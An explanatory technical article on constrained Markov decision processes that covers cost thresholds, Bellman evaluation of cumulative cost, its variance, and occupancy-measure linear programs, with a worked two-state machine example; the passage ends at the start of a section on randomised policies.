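# Constrained Markov decision processes with cumulative cost limits: formulation, Bellman evaluation and cost gradients

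## What is a constrained Markov decision process, and what does its threshold limit?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. The decision-maker tries to maximize one quantity, the reward, while keeping the expected total of another, the cost, under a fixed limit. Operations researchers developed the model for problems such as routing calls through a telephone network. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, later adopted it to train robots and other controllers under safety limits.

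### States, actions and reward

Without the cost, a constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step, the system is in some state and the decision-maker picks an action. The decision-maker then receives a reward, and the system moves at random to a next state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. A probability distribution over starting states completes the model.

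Suppose, for example, that a machine has two states, normal operation (S) and a hazard such as a jam (H). In S, the operator can run the machine slow or fast. Running it fast earns a higher reward but may jam it. In H, the operator has no choice to make. Every episode starts in S.

| State | Action | Reward | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | slow | 1 | 0 | S |
| S | fast | 2 | 0 | H with probability 0.5, otherwise S |
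| H | no choice | 0 | 1 | S |

A policy π is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. It is stationary if those probabilities stay the same at every step, whatever happened before. Since S is the only state with a choice, a single number p, the probability of "fast", specifies a stationary policy for the machine.

To compare policies one needs a single figure for a stream of rewards that may never end. The usual choice is a discounted sum, in which each later step counts less than the one before by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to below 1:

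J_R(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over the random starting state, the actions the policy draws, and the transitions that follow. The machine has γ = 0.9, so the policy that always runs slow has J_R = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

Cumulative costs are easier to picture if we treat the discount factor γ as the probability that the process continues after each step. Then γᵗ is the probability that it is still running at step t, and J_R is the expected undiscounted sum of rewards until it ends. With γ = 0.9, the average run lasts ten steps.

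### The cost and its threshold

A CMDP adds a cost function, which attaches a number c to each step just as the reward function does, and a threshold d. The cumulative cost has the same form as the cumulative reward:

J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + … ]

and the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) over policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the constraint is feasible. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the general case, with cost functions C₁, …, C_m and corresponding limits d₁, …, d_m, where a feasible policy has to meet every limit. The paper searches only among stationary policies. Under mild technical conditions, this does not worsen the best achievable result, because at least one optimal policy is stationary.

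For the machine, d = 2. Under the second reading of γ, this allows at most two jams on average before the process ends. The machine never jams if it always runs slow, so that policy is feasible, with J_R = 10. Always running fast raises J_R to about 13.8, but its cumulative cost of about 3.10 exceeds the limit. A policy that chooses between slow and fast with equal probability in S (p = 0.5) has J_R of about 12.2 and J_C of about 1.84, so it is feasible, and the best feasible p is slightly higher. These figures come from Bellman equations, which relate the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it.

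### An average over runs and starting states

The threshold d limits the expected cumulative cost, so individual runs can exceed it. Under the coin-tossing policy, for example, a run in which the machine jams at steps 1, 3 and 5 has already accumulated a cost of 0.9 + 0.729 + 0.590 = 2.22, which is more than d = 2. The policy leads from S to a jam with probability 0.25, so one run in 64 begins this way, and other runs exceed 2 later. The policy is still feasible because runs with lower costs keep the average within the limit.

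Geibel (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, raised this point with the example of a battery-powered robot that must collect as many items as it can. He wrote that one can argue an expectation makes no sense for the battery, since the owner wants the robot never to run flat, or to do so only with some small allowed probability. He therefore treated a limit on the probability of a bad run as a separate problem. A limit on the average does constrain individual runs when the threshold is zero and the cost is never negative, because the average can then be zero only if practically every run has zero cost. In the machine example, p = 0 would then be the only feasible policy.

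The threshold also does not bound the cost of a single step. No step of the machine costs more than 1, so a limit of 2 could not restrict one. Some real limits do apply at every step, and a CMDP then solves an easier problem than the real one. In *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Chen, Dong and Wang (2021) study a service system in which a manager routes several classes of customers to pools of servers. Each pool always has a fixed number of servers, but their CMDP imposes the capacity limits only on average. They describe this as a relaxation of the original problem, and they have to modify the resulting policy before it fits the real system. In their experiments, the modified policies did at least as well as the best existing ones. Averaging can therefore be a useful approximation, but the policy still has to be checked against the hard limit.

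The expectation also averages over starting states. If the machine starts jammed, in state H, the coin-tossing policy has an average cost of 2.65, because the first jam is certain and undiscounted. If one run in ten starts in H and the rest start in S, the overall average is 1.92. The policy is then feasible under the limit of 2, even though runs from H exceed that limit on average.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a small example in which the starting distribution determines which policies are feasible. Restated in terms of costs, the example has a left state and a right state. Moving from left to right costs 1, staying on the left costs 0, and a step in the right state costs −1. The threshold is 0, and γ is 0, so only the first step counts. If half the runs start on the left, every policy is feasible, because the negative costs from runs that start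 on the right offset the cost of moving, even if the policy always moves. If three quarters start on the left, the policy must stay there with probability at least 2/3. If all runs start on the left, it must never move. A policy that was feasible in training may therefore become infeasible when deployment begins from other states.

### Three ways to add up the cost

Discounting is only one of the ways to turn a stream of costs into a number. A designer can instead sum the costs over a fixed number of steps N, the finite-horizon version, or take the average cost per step as the run grows without end. The coin-tossing policy gives quite different figures under each:

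| Version | Cumulative cost | Policy p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted | E[ c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + … ] | 1.84 at γ = 0.9 |
| Finite horizon | E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{N−1} ] | 1.84 for N = 10; 19.84 for N = 100 |
| Long-run average | limit of E[ c₀ + … + c_{N−1} ] / N as N grows | 0.20 |

The effect of a threshold of 2 therefore depends on which version of the cost it limits. A limit of 2 on the discounted sum rules out always running fast. The same limit on a 100-step sum would force the operator to run slow almost all the time, and on the long-run average it would rule out nothing, since the cost per step never exceeds 1.

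The versions also differ in how much weight they give to early and late costs. With γ = 0.9, a jam at step 100 adds less than 0.00003 to the discounted sum, so a policy that does little harm early could be feasible even if it does severe harm later. The long-run average is instead insensitive to early costs, and is zero even when a thousand jams occur at the start, as long as none follow. A finite-horizon sum weights all steps up to the horizon equally and excludes later ones. With a finite horizon, the best action may also depend on how many steps remain, which a stationary policy cannot take into account.

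Mistakes creep in when people move between versions. Suppose an engineer will tolerate 25 units of cost in a run of 1,000 steps and plans to train with γ = 0.99. Spread evenly, 25 units are 0.025 per step, and the discounted sum is

0.025 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 2.5.

The discounted threshold should be about 2.5. An engineer who leaves d at 25 has allowed 0.25 units per step, or 250 per run, ten times what was intended. This conversion assumes that the units are spread evenly over the run. The discounted total of 25 units is about 22.2 if they fall one per step on the first 25 steps, and about 0.001 if they fall on the last 25. No single factor converts a discounted limit into an undiscounted one for every policy, so anyone who cares about the undiscounted count has to measure it separately.

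Some authors, including Chen and colleagues, change the unit again by multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − γ. The machine's limit of 2 then becomes 0.2, and the engineer's 2.5 becomes 0.025, which is again the cost per step. The scaled number is easier to interpret. Because each step in H costs exactly 1, the machine's limit is now a cap of 20 per cent on the discounted share of time it spends jammed. Chen and colleagues also phrase the problem as minimising one cost while keeping others under their limits, which is the same problem with the sign of the reward reversed.

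Papers also differ in the sign of the constraint. Szepesvári gives every constraint its own reward function, whose expected discounted sum must stay at or above a threshold θ. A cost limit takes this form when the constraint reward is −c and θ is −d. Each jam then has a constraint reward of −1, and the sum must be at least −2. Geibel also uses the "at least" form and points out that it covers limits on spending, minimum gains, and mixtures of positive and negative numbers. A robot's required success rate is an example of a minimum gain. The two conventions describe the same set of problems, but copying a threshold from a paper that uses one into code written for the other can reverse the constraint.

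### Why set a separate limit

An alternative to constraining the cost is to subtract w times the cost from the reward at every step, for some weight w, and solve an ordinary MDP. Achiam and colleagues argue that it is often more convenient to specify a reward and constraints than to specify the desired behaviour through the reward alone. Their example is an industrial robot arm that, while learning to assemble a new product, could damage itself or the plant around it, or injure people nearby.

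A limit is convenient largely because it is stated in the same units as the cost. A plant manager can probably say how many jams per shift are acceptable, but would find it harder to say how many units of reward one jam is worth. The weight that produces the intended number of jams also depends on everything else in the model. If both rewards for the machine double, the weight must double too to have the same effect, while the limit of two jams does not need to change. If new parts make jams rarer, an old weight may encourage more fast running, and nobody can tell from the weight alone how many jams will result.

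Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If so, a separate limit should be unnecessary. Szepesvári starts from this hypothesis but concludes that CMDPs are a different class of problem and that combining the rewards is not enough in general. In practice, combining them may work nearly as well. Geibel generated random MDPs with between 2 and 50 states and compared a linear program containing the constraint with a method that maximises a weighted sum. To his surprise, the weighted sum did about as well. But he still had to try one weight after another until the policy met the threshold, so the choice of weight depended on the limit.

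If nobody can say how much cost is tolerable, the threshold d is as arbitrary as w.

### From linear programs to reinforcement learning

The first methods for constrained problems came out of linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear inequalities. Around 1960 several researchers showed how to write ordinary MDPs as linear programs. In one version, the unknowns are how often the process is in each state and takes each action there. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so a cost limit adds one more linear inequality. Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on finite Markov decision processes has a chapter on constrained problems. In *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (1972), Derman and Veinott gave an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost under linear side conditions on the frequencies. Their algorithm allowed for fixed, non-random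 policies that split the states into separate groups that the process never leaves, a case that earlier solutions had excluded.

By the 1990s the theory covered discounted problems with infinitely many states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) studies how to maximise one discounted reward subject to several inequality constraints on others. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman (1998) derived linear programs for problems with total expected cost, which includes discounted cost as a special case.

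Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* followed in 1999, and most later papers on the subject cite it for the basic results. Its worked example is a queue with one server, where a controller decides how freely to admit customers and how fast to serve them. The example reflects the fact that much of the demand for such models came from communication networks. Altman explains in his survey chapter *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* that telephone calls had all needed the same resources and quality of service, whereas newer networks carried voice, video and data together, each with its own requirements for delay, loss and throughput. Some of these networks guaranteed each session bounds on such quantities by contract. Such bounds translate readily into thresholds, and an operator can then maximise throughput subject to them. Chen and colleagues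 credit the book with further applications in hospital admissions and infrastructure maintenance.

Reinforcement learning researchers took up CMDPs later. In 2006, Geibel remarked that the field had hardly considered problems with several competing objectives. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues wrote that linear programming solves finite CMDPs with known models, but that methods for high-dimensional control were lacking. Their own method trained neural-network policies with thousands of parameters on simulated robots. By 2020, Szepesvári was describing a growing interest in CMDPs among reinforcement learning researchers. The linear programs require all the transition probabilities and become unwieldy as the number of states and actions grows. A learning algorithm usually has only recorded runs, so it must estimate J_C before comparing it with d.

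## How does a Bellman equation give the cumulative cost of a policy?

The cumulative cost J_C is an average over endless runs, and even the two-state machine has infinitely many of them. With Bellman equations, we can compute this average without listing the runs, by solving one equation for each of the machine's two states. The equations are named after Richard Bellman, who worked on dynamic programming in the 1950s.

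### Cost values of states and actions

The cost value function V_C(s) is the expected discounted cost of following a policy from state s onwards:

V_C(s) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ], starting from s₀ = s

Q_C(s, a) is the same expectation when the first action is a and the policy picks every later action. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s) is the extra future cost that action a brings compared with the policy's average action, so a negative advantage is desirable. Achiam and colleagues define V_C, Q_C and A_C by replacing the reward with the cost in the standard definitions.

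J_C, the cost compared with the threshold d, is the average of V_C over the starting states. Every run of the machine starts in S, so its J_C is V_C(S). V_C(H) affects the constraint only through V_C(S).

The meaning of V_C depends on the cost. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) uses a cost of 1 when the system violates a safety requirement and 0 otherwise, and ends the episode at a violation. V_C at the start is then a discounted probability of failure, which makes a threshold such as 0.05 easy to interpret. However, this figure can understate the actual probability of failure because discounting gives later failures less weight.

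### Splitting off the first step

Let G be the discounted total cost of a run. It consists of the first cost plus the discounted total of everything that follows:

G = c + γG′

Here G′ is the total from the next state s′, counted as if the run began there. By the Markov property, what happens after s′ does not depend on how the process got there, so the average of G′ is V_C(s′). Averaging over the first action and the next state gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

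V_C(s) = E[ c + γV_C(s′) ]

Jamieson gives the same proof for rewards in lectures on statistical reinforcement learning at the University of Washington. If the first action is fixed at a, the right-hand side is Q_C(s, a) instead. V_C(s) is the average of Q_C(s, a) over the policy's actions.

The proof holds whatever c measures, such as jams, fuel or money, and c can be negative. The policy must be fixed and stationary. If the operator slowed down after the third jam, two runs now in S could have different expected costs, so a single value for S would not be enough. The equation evaluates a policy without improving it, unlike the Bellman optimality equation, which takes the best action in each state.

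The total also has to be a sum, because the Bellman equation relies on the expectation of a sum being the sum of the expectations. The expected largest cost in a run, for example, can't be computed from the current cost and the expected largest later cost alone. Suppose the current step costs 1 and the largest later cost is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The largest later cost averages 1, but the largest cost overall is 1 or 2, which averages 1.5. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) extends the Bellman equation to other totals that can be built up one step at a time, but its proof that the solution is unique needs an extra condition on how each step enters the total.

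In the machine, a step in S costs nothing and leads to a jam with probability p/2, where p is the probability of running fast. The two equations are

V_C(S) = 0.9 [ (1 − p/2) V_C(S) + (p/2) V_C(H) ]

V_C(H) = 1 + 0.9 V_C(S)

and substituting the second into the first gives

V_C(S) = 4.5p / (1 + 0.45p).

This formula gives the earlier figures of 1.84 for p = 0.5 and 3.10 for p = 1. Its value reaches the limit of 2 at p = 5/9, where V_C(H) is 2.8. Because J_R also rises with p, the best feasible choice is p = 5/9, which gives a J_R of about 12.44.

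Under this policy, Q_C(S, slow) is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Running fast leads to S or H with equal probability, so Q_C(S, fast) is 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16. The advantages are −0.2 and +0.16. They sum to zero when weighted by the action probabilities 4/9 and 5/9, as the advantages in a state always do when weighted by the policy.

### One matrix for the reward and every cost

For a model with many states, it is easier to collect the values in a vector. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under policy π, and let c_π be the vector of expected one-step costs. The Bellman equation becomes V_C = c_π + γP_πV_C, and solving for V_C gives

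V_C = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ c_π

where I is the identity matrix.

The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, prove this by noting that every entry of P_πx is an average of entries of x. The largest entry of γP_πx is therefore at most γ times the largest entry of x, ignoring signs, and subtracting it from x cannot give zero unless x was zero to begin with. They also interpret the inverse as a table of discounted visits. For the machine at p = 5/9, the table is:

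| Starting state | Discounted visits to S | Discounted visits to H |
|---|---|---|
| S | 8 | 2 |
| H | 7.2 | 2.8 |

Each row adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. A visit to H has a cost of 1, so the last column is V_C. The average reward per visit to S is 14/9, so the cumulative reward from S is 8 × 14/9 ≈ 12.44.

The reward and each cost have their own Bellman equations, but for a fixed policy these equations all share one transition matrix. If the plant also limits fuel and each fast step burns 0.9 units, the cumulative fuel use from S is 8 × 5/9 × 0.9 = 4, which we can calculate without inverting another matrix. Changing the policy changes the transition matrix, and therefore every value.

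### Repeated sweeps

Inverting a matrix takes a lot of computation when there are many states. Instead, we can start with any guess V and repeatedly replace it with c_π + γP_πV. Each update of all the states is called a sweep.

If we apply one sweep to two different guesses, V and V′, the costs cancel in the difference, leaving γP_π(V − V′). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the rows of P_π sum to 1, so averaging cannot enlarge the biggest gap between the guesses, and multiplying by γ then shrinks it. Such an update is called a contraction. The Bellman equation cannot have two different solutions, because a sweep would leave both unchanged but would also have to bring them closer together. If V′ is the true V_C, the gap is the error, so each sweep reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*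 (2026) uses Banach's fixed-point theorem to show that there is exactly one solution and that the sweeps approach it from any starting guess.

For p = 5/9 and a first guess of zero, the sweeps give:

| Sweep | V_C(S) | V_C(H) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.4125 | 1.225 | 1.5875 |
| 4 | 0.5744 | 1.3713 | 1.4288 |
| Limit | 2 | 2.8 | 0 |

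V_C(S) comes within 0.01 of 2 after 52 sweeps. Convergence is slower when the discount factor is closer to 1. Cutting the error bound tenfold takes 22 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 230 at γ = 0.99.

Stopping too early can make a policy that violates the constraint appear feasible. After n sweeps from zero, the estimate is the expected discounted cost of the first n steps, so it is too low if costs are never negative. After ten sweeps, the policy that always runs fast has an estimated cost of 1.94 and appears feasible, although its true cost is 3.10. The contraction property gives a safer stopping rule because it limits the remaining error to at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest change in the last sweep, or nine times that change at γ = 0.9.

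With a finite horizon of N steps, the recursion simply runs backwards from the end. Set V_N(s) = 0 for every state, since no cost follows the last step, and then compute

V_t(s) = E[ c_t + V_{t+1}(s′) ]

for t = N − 1 down to 0. The answer is exact after N sweeps, even without discounting, and the policy may differ from step to step. At p = 5/9, the expected number of jams from S is 0 with one step left, 0.278 with two and 0.478 with three. Over ten steps it is 2.004, so a policy that exactly meets the discounted limit of 2 would just miss the same limit on a ten-step sum. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) runs the same recursion on sets of values, starting from zero after the last step, to find every value that some deterministic policy can achieve.

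### Estimating the values from recorded runs

All these calculations require the transition probabilities. Without them, the most direct approach is Monte Carlo evaluation, which runs the policy many times from the same state and averages the total discounted costs of the runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this needs no model but can't give an estimate until enough of each run's future is known. For the machine, cutting each run off after 100 steps changes its total by less than 0.0003.

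Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, updates the estimate after every step instead. When the process moves from s to s′ at cost c, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ c + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where α is a small step size. The quantity in square brackets is the TD error. Suppose the current estimates are 1.5 for S and 2.5 for H, and the machine jams. The new evidence for S is 0 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25, so the TD error is 0.75, and with α = 0.1 the estimate for S rises to 1.575. If the machine had stayed in S, the estimate would have fallen to 1.485.

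Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. It lets the learner use each step immediately, and the updates are usually less noisy because they do not depend on the rest of the run. But a wrong value for H also distorts the value for S until the learner corrects it.

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, treat TD learning as stochastic approximation, a way of solving an equation using noisy samples. TD learning is model-free, and they contrast it with model-based methods, which first estimate the transition probabilities and then calculate as if the estimates were exact. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they report that model-based methods can use limited data as efficiently as possible, whereas many classical model-free methods are less efficient in some regimes. Model-based evaluation also suits constrained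 problems because the same estimated transition matrix can be used to evaluate the reward and all the costs. An engineer who adds a fuel limit later can calculate a policy's expected fuel use without collecting new runs, as long as the fuel use of each action is known.

Discounted TD learning with a separate estimate for each state converges if the learner keeps visiting all the relevant states and reduces the step size at a suitable rate. Convergence is harder to guarantee for long-run average cost. *On the Divergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning without Local Clocks* (2026) shows that an average-reward version of TD can diverge when its step size depends on the total number of steps taken, rather than on how often the learner has visited each state.

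### When the states do not fit in a table

A robot with continuous joint angles has too many states for a table, so the learner approximates V_C or Q_C with a critic, which is a function with adjustable parameters. The simplest critic is linear. It describes each state with a few numerical features and estimates the value as a weighted sum of them.

If no choice of weights reproduces V_C exactly, the TD estimate will have some error. *Policy Evaluation with Variance Related Risk Criteria in Markov Decision Processes* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2013) bounds this error for runs that eventually end. It is at most 1/(1 − β) times the smallest error that the features allow, where β < 1 is the contraction factor of the approximate update. With β = 0.9, the error could be up to ten times that minimum. The error matters near the threshold, where a policy with a true cumulative cost of 2.2 would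 pass if its estimate were 0.2 too low.

That bound applies to on-policy data, which come from running the policy being evaluated. With off-policy data, which come from a different policy, the estimates may not converge. Suppose two states alternate at zero cost, and a critic with one weight w values them at w and 2w. The correct weight is 0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, a step from the first state to the second has a TD error of 1.8w − w = 0.8w, so it increases w by 8 per cent. The step back would reduce w by 22 per cent, but if the data contain only steps from the first state, w grows without limit.

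With linear function approximation, on-policy TD converges, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997, but examples from the 1990s show that off-policy TD can diverge. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025), which reviews these results, proves that off-policy TD(0) converges for reversible chains, whose long-run behaviour looks the same forwards and backwards in time. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes two modified algorithms, GTD2 and TDC, that address divergence more generally. Both are designed for linear critics, but most current systems use neural networks. According to *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026), nobody had previously published a convergence analysis of TDC with a neural network, and its own analysis covers a two-layer network.

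### How much the cumulative cost varies between runs

An average over recorded runs also needs an error bar, which depends on how much the totals differ from run to run. A second Bellman equation supplies this. Squaring G = c + γG′ gives c² + 2γcG′ + γ²G′², and averaging gives an equation for the second moment M(s), the expected square of the cumulative cost:

M(s) = E[ c² + 2γcV_C(s′) + γ²M(s′) ]

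Tamar and colleagues credit this equation to Sobel (1982) and extend it to undiscounted runs that end. The middle term contains V_C, so V_C must be computed first or learned alongside M. Given V_C, the equation is linear in M, and the same arguments apply with γ² in place of γ.

For the machine at p = 5/9, where V_C(S) = 2, the equations are

M(S) = 0.81 [ (13/18) M(S) + (5/18) M(H) ]

M(H) = 1 + 1.8 × 2 + 0.81 M(S)

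and the solution has M(S) ≈ 4.447. Subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of 0.447, so the standard deviation is 0.668. The average of 100 independent runs therefore has a standard error of about 0.067. That is just about enough to tell the coin-tossing policy, with its cost of 1.84, from one that sits exactly at the limit. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 4,500 runs.

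These figures assume that the engineer discounts the costs in each run. The engineer could instead stop each run with probability 1 − γ = 0.1 after every step and count the jams without discounting. The mean, J_C, is still 2, but the variance rises to 5.2, so this method needs nearly twelve times as many runs to estimate J_C with the same precision.

The variance also has its own equation, which *Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018) uses instead of the second moment. In the simplest case, the variance at s is the expected squared TD error plus γ² times the expected variance at s′. In the machine, staying in S gives a TD error of −0.2 and a jam gives 0.52. The average square is 0.104, and solving for the variance gives 0.447 again. Tamar and colleagues had avoided a variance equation because it is not linear when the mean and the variance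 are both unknown. But with approximate critics, separate errors in M and V_C can make the estimated variance, M − V_C², negative, so their method adds a constraint to prevent this.

Learning both quantities from samples is also harder to analyse than learning the mean alone. Sangadi, L.A. and Jagannathan (2024), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of an Actor-Critic Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, prove that the mean squared error of a linear TD method falls in proportion to 1/t after t updates. Because of the middle term, the basic version needs a step size based on properties of the model that are usually unknown. They remove this requirement by adding a penalty on large weights. *A Greedy Approach to Adapting the Trace Parameter for Temporal Difference Learning* (2016) shows that, with off-policy data, correcting for the difference between the two policies can make the variance of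 the return infinite, in which case a standard error calculated from the runs would mean little.

### Cost already incurred

V_C covers only future costs, but some calculations also need the cost so far. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) use the mean and variance of the cumulative cost to limit the probability that a run exceeds a set amount. Their method requires writing the squared total as a sum of one-step terms. If y_t is the discounted cost accumulated before step t, then step t adds 2y_tγᵗc_t + γ²ᵗc_t² to the square. This term depends on past costs through y_t, so they add y_t and γᵗ to the state. The ordinary Bellman equation then applies, but the state space is larger.

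Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, estimate the past cost from the current state instead. Their backward value function gives the expected cost collected so far by a run that is now in state s. It satisfies a Bellman equation that runs in the opposite direction:

B(s) = E[ c(s) + B(s_prev) ]

where s_prev is the state one step earlier. Bayes' rule gives the probabilities of the earlier states: the chance of having come from s_prev is the forward probability of moving from s_prev to s, times the long-run share of time spent in s_prev, divided by the share spent in s. The machine must have been in S before a jam. At p = 5/9, it spends 18/23 of its time in S and 5/23 in H, so a machine now in S was jammed one step ago with probability 5/18. Over the last ten steps, counting the present one, it has jammed 2.00 times on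 average if it is now in S and 2.79 times if it is now in H.

Satija and colleagues prove that the backward equation has a unique solution, which can be learned from ordinary forward runs. After a step from s to s′, the learner moves its estimate for s′ towards c(s′) + B(s), which is a TD update with the roles of s and s′ swapped. The theory assumes that every policy eventually visits all states and that the process has settled into its long-run frequencies. The second assumption can be badly wrong near the start of a run, because a machine on its second step cannot have jammed twice. The estimate also averages over histories, so a run with five jams and a run with none get the same estimate whenever both are in S.

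The backward function turns the limit on a whole run into one limit per state. Satija and colleagues add the past and future costs at each state, subtract the current cost because both include it, and require the result to stay within the threshold. An algorithm can check this state by state while it changes the policy. The requirement is generally stricter than the original constraint, so the final policy may earn less reward than the best feasible one, and they leave open how much less. Their guarantee that a feasible policy stays feasible also allows only small updates. For runs of 100 steps that cost at most 1 each, it lets a policy with one unit of cost to spare change its probability of running fast by at most 0.00005 per update, and it allows no change to a policy that has reached the limit.

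## What does an optimal policy look like, and can a Bellman equation find it?

We found the machine's best policy by raising p until the cumulative cost reached 2. This was easy because p was the only number to choose. In a model with many states, a policy has a probability for every action in every state, and J_C is a complicated function of them all. Even for the machine, J_C = 4.5p/(1 + 0.45p) is nonlinear in p. The standard approach is to describe a policy by how often each state-action pair occurs under it, because reward and cost are both linear in these frequencies.

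### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure ν of a policy gives the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state taking each action:

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γᵗ P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If γ is the probability that the process continues after each step, ν(s, a) is the probability that its last state and action are s and a.

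To get the cumulative cost from ν, write the expected cost at step t as the sum of P(s_t = s, a_t = a) c(s, a) over all states and actions. Multiplying by γᵗ, adding up the steps and collecting the terms for each pair (s, a) gives

J_C = ⟨ν, c⟩ / (1 − γ)

where ⟨ν, c⟩ is the sum of ν(s, a) c(s, a) over all pairs. The same formula with r in place of c gives J_R. At p = 5/9, the machine makes 8 discounted visits to S and 2 to H, so ν(S) = 0.8 and ν(H) = 0.2. Dividing the time in S between the two actions gives ν(S, fast) ≈ 0.444 and ν(S, slow) ≈ 0.356. J_C is then 0.2/0.1 = 2, and J_R is (0.356 + 2 × 0.444)/0.1 ≈ 12.44.

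Not every set of shares is possible. The process can be in state s only because it started there or because it moved there from the state one step earlier. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, separating the term for t = 0 from the rest of the sum gives one flow equation per state:

Σ_a ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} ν(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

For the machine, the equation for H is ν(H) = 0.45 ν(S, fast), because half of the fast steps cause a jam one step later. Putting this into the equation for S and simplifying leaves

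ν(S, slow) + 1.45 ν(S, fast) = 1.

### Why stationary policies are enough

In a discounted problem with finitely many states and actions, an operator who bases decisions on the whole history, for example by slowing down after a jam, cannot do better than the best stationary policy. Szepesvári proves this by showing that for any policy π, some stationary policy π′ has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same J_R and the same J_C for every cost.

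To construct π′, take the share of the time in each state that π spends on each action:

π′(a | s) = ν(s, a) / ν(s)

where ν(s) is the total share of time in s. In states that π never visits, any choice will do. Substituting ν(s, a) = ν(s) π′(a | s) into the flow equations turns them into

ν = (1 − γ) μ + γ ν P_π′

with ν and μ written as rows. The occupancy of π′ satisfies the same equation, which has only one solution because I − γP_π′ has an inverse. So π and π′ spend the same share of time in each state, and by construction they divide it between the actions in the same way. The argument also works in reverse: any non-negative numbers that satisfy the flow equations are the occupancy measure of the stationary policy obtained by this division.

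Suppose a cautious operator runs fast until the first jam and slow ever after. The expected discounted counts are 1.82 fast steps, 0.82 jams and 7.36 slow steps. The matching stationary policy has p = 1.82/(1.82 + 7.36) ≈ 0.198, and both policies have J_C ≈ 0.82 and J_R = 11. The policies match only in expected sums. In a single run, the cautious operator jams at most once, while the stationary policy can jam many times.

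Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, note that an average-reward CMDP may have no optimal stationary policy, even if the decision-maker can always get from any recurring state to any other. Consider a machine that can idle, which earns and costs nothing, or run, which earns 1 and costs 1 per step. Switching between the two takes a step that earns nothing and costs 1, and the average cost may not exceed 0.5. An operator who alternates between the modes but switches ever more rarely reaches an average reward of 0.5. A stationary policy that keeps switching with fixed probabilities spends a fixed fraction of its steps switching, and one that stops switching stays in one mode forever. Stationary policies can therefore get arbitrarily close to 0.5, but none reaches it. Because of such cases, Yu and colleagues have to assume that an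 optimal stationary policy exists.

### The linear program

Since the flow equations describe exactly the achievable occupancy measures, we can solve the CMDP by choosing ν directly:

maximise ⟨ν, r⟩
subject to the flow equations, ν ≥ 0, and ⟨ν, c⟩ ≤ (1 − γ) d.

This is a linear program with one unknown for each state-action pair, one equation for each state and one inequality for each cost limit. Its dual has a multiplier for each cost limit.

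For the machine, once ν(S, fast) is chosen, the flow equations determine the other shares. The reward per step, 1 + 0.55 ν(S, fast), increases with ν(S, fast), so the optimal policy uses the largest value that the limit 0.45 ν(S, fast) ≤ 0.2 allows, which is 4/9. Dividing this by ν(S) = 0.8 gives p* = 5/9. The optimal J_R is 112/9.

The same equations show how reward trades off against cost. J_R is 10 + 5.5 ν(S, fast) and J_C is 4.5 ν(S, fast), so every policy for the machine, stationary or not, satisfies

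J_R = 10 + (11/9) J_C.

The approach extends to infinitely many states. Eitan Altman's *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* proves that stationary policies are optimal for discounted problems with countable state and action spaces, and derives a linear program with countably many unknowns. A computer can't be expected to solve such a program exactly in finitely many steps, so the paper gives two finite approximation schemes that converge to the right answer. Altman also found that the infinite problem is sometimes easier to solve than a large finite one, and used the solution of an infinite queueing problem to build a nearly optimal policy for queues of limited length.

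### Why the best policy randomises

The machine has two deterministic stationary policies, "always slow" and "always fast", and only the first is feasible. An operator who must pick one of them therefore earns a reward of 10, which is 2.44 less than with p = 5/9.

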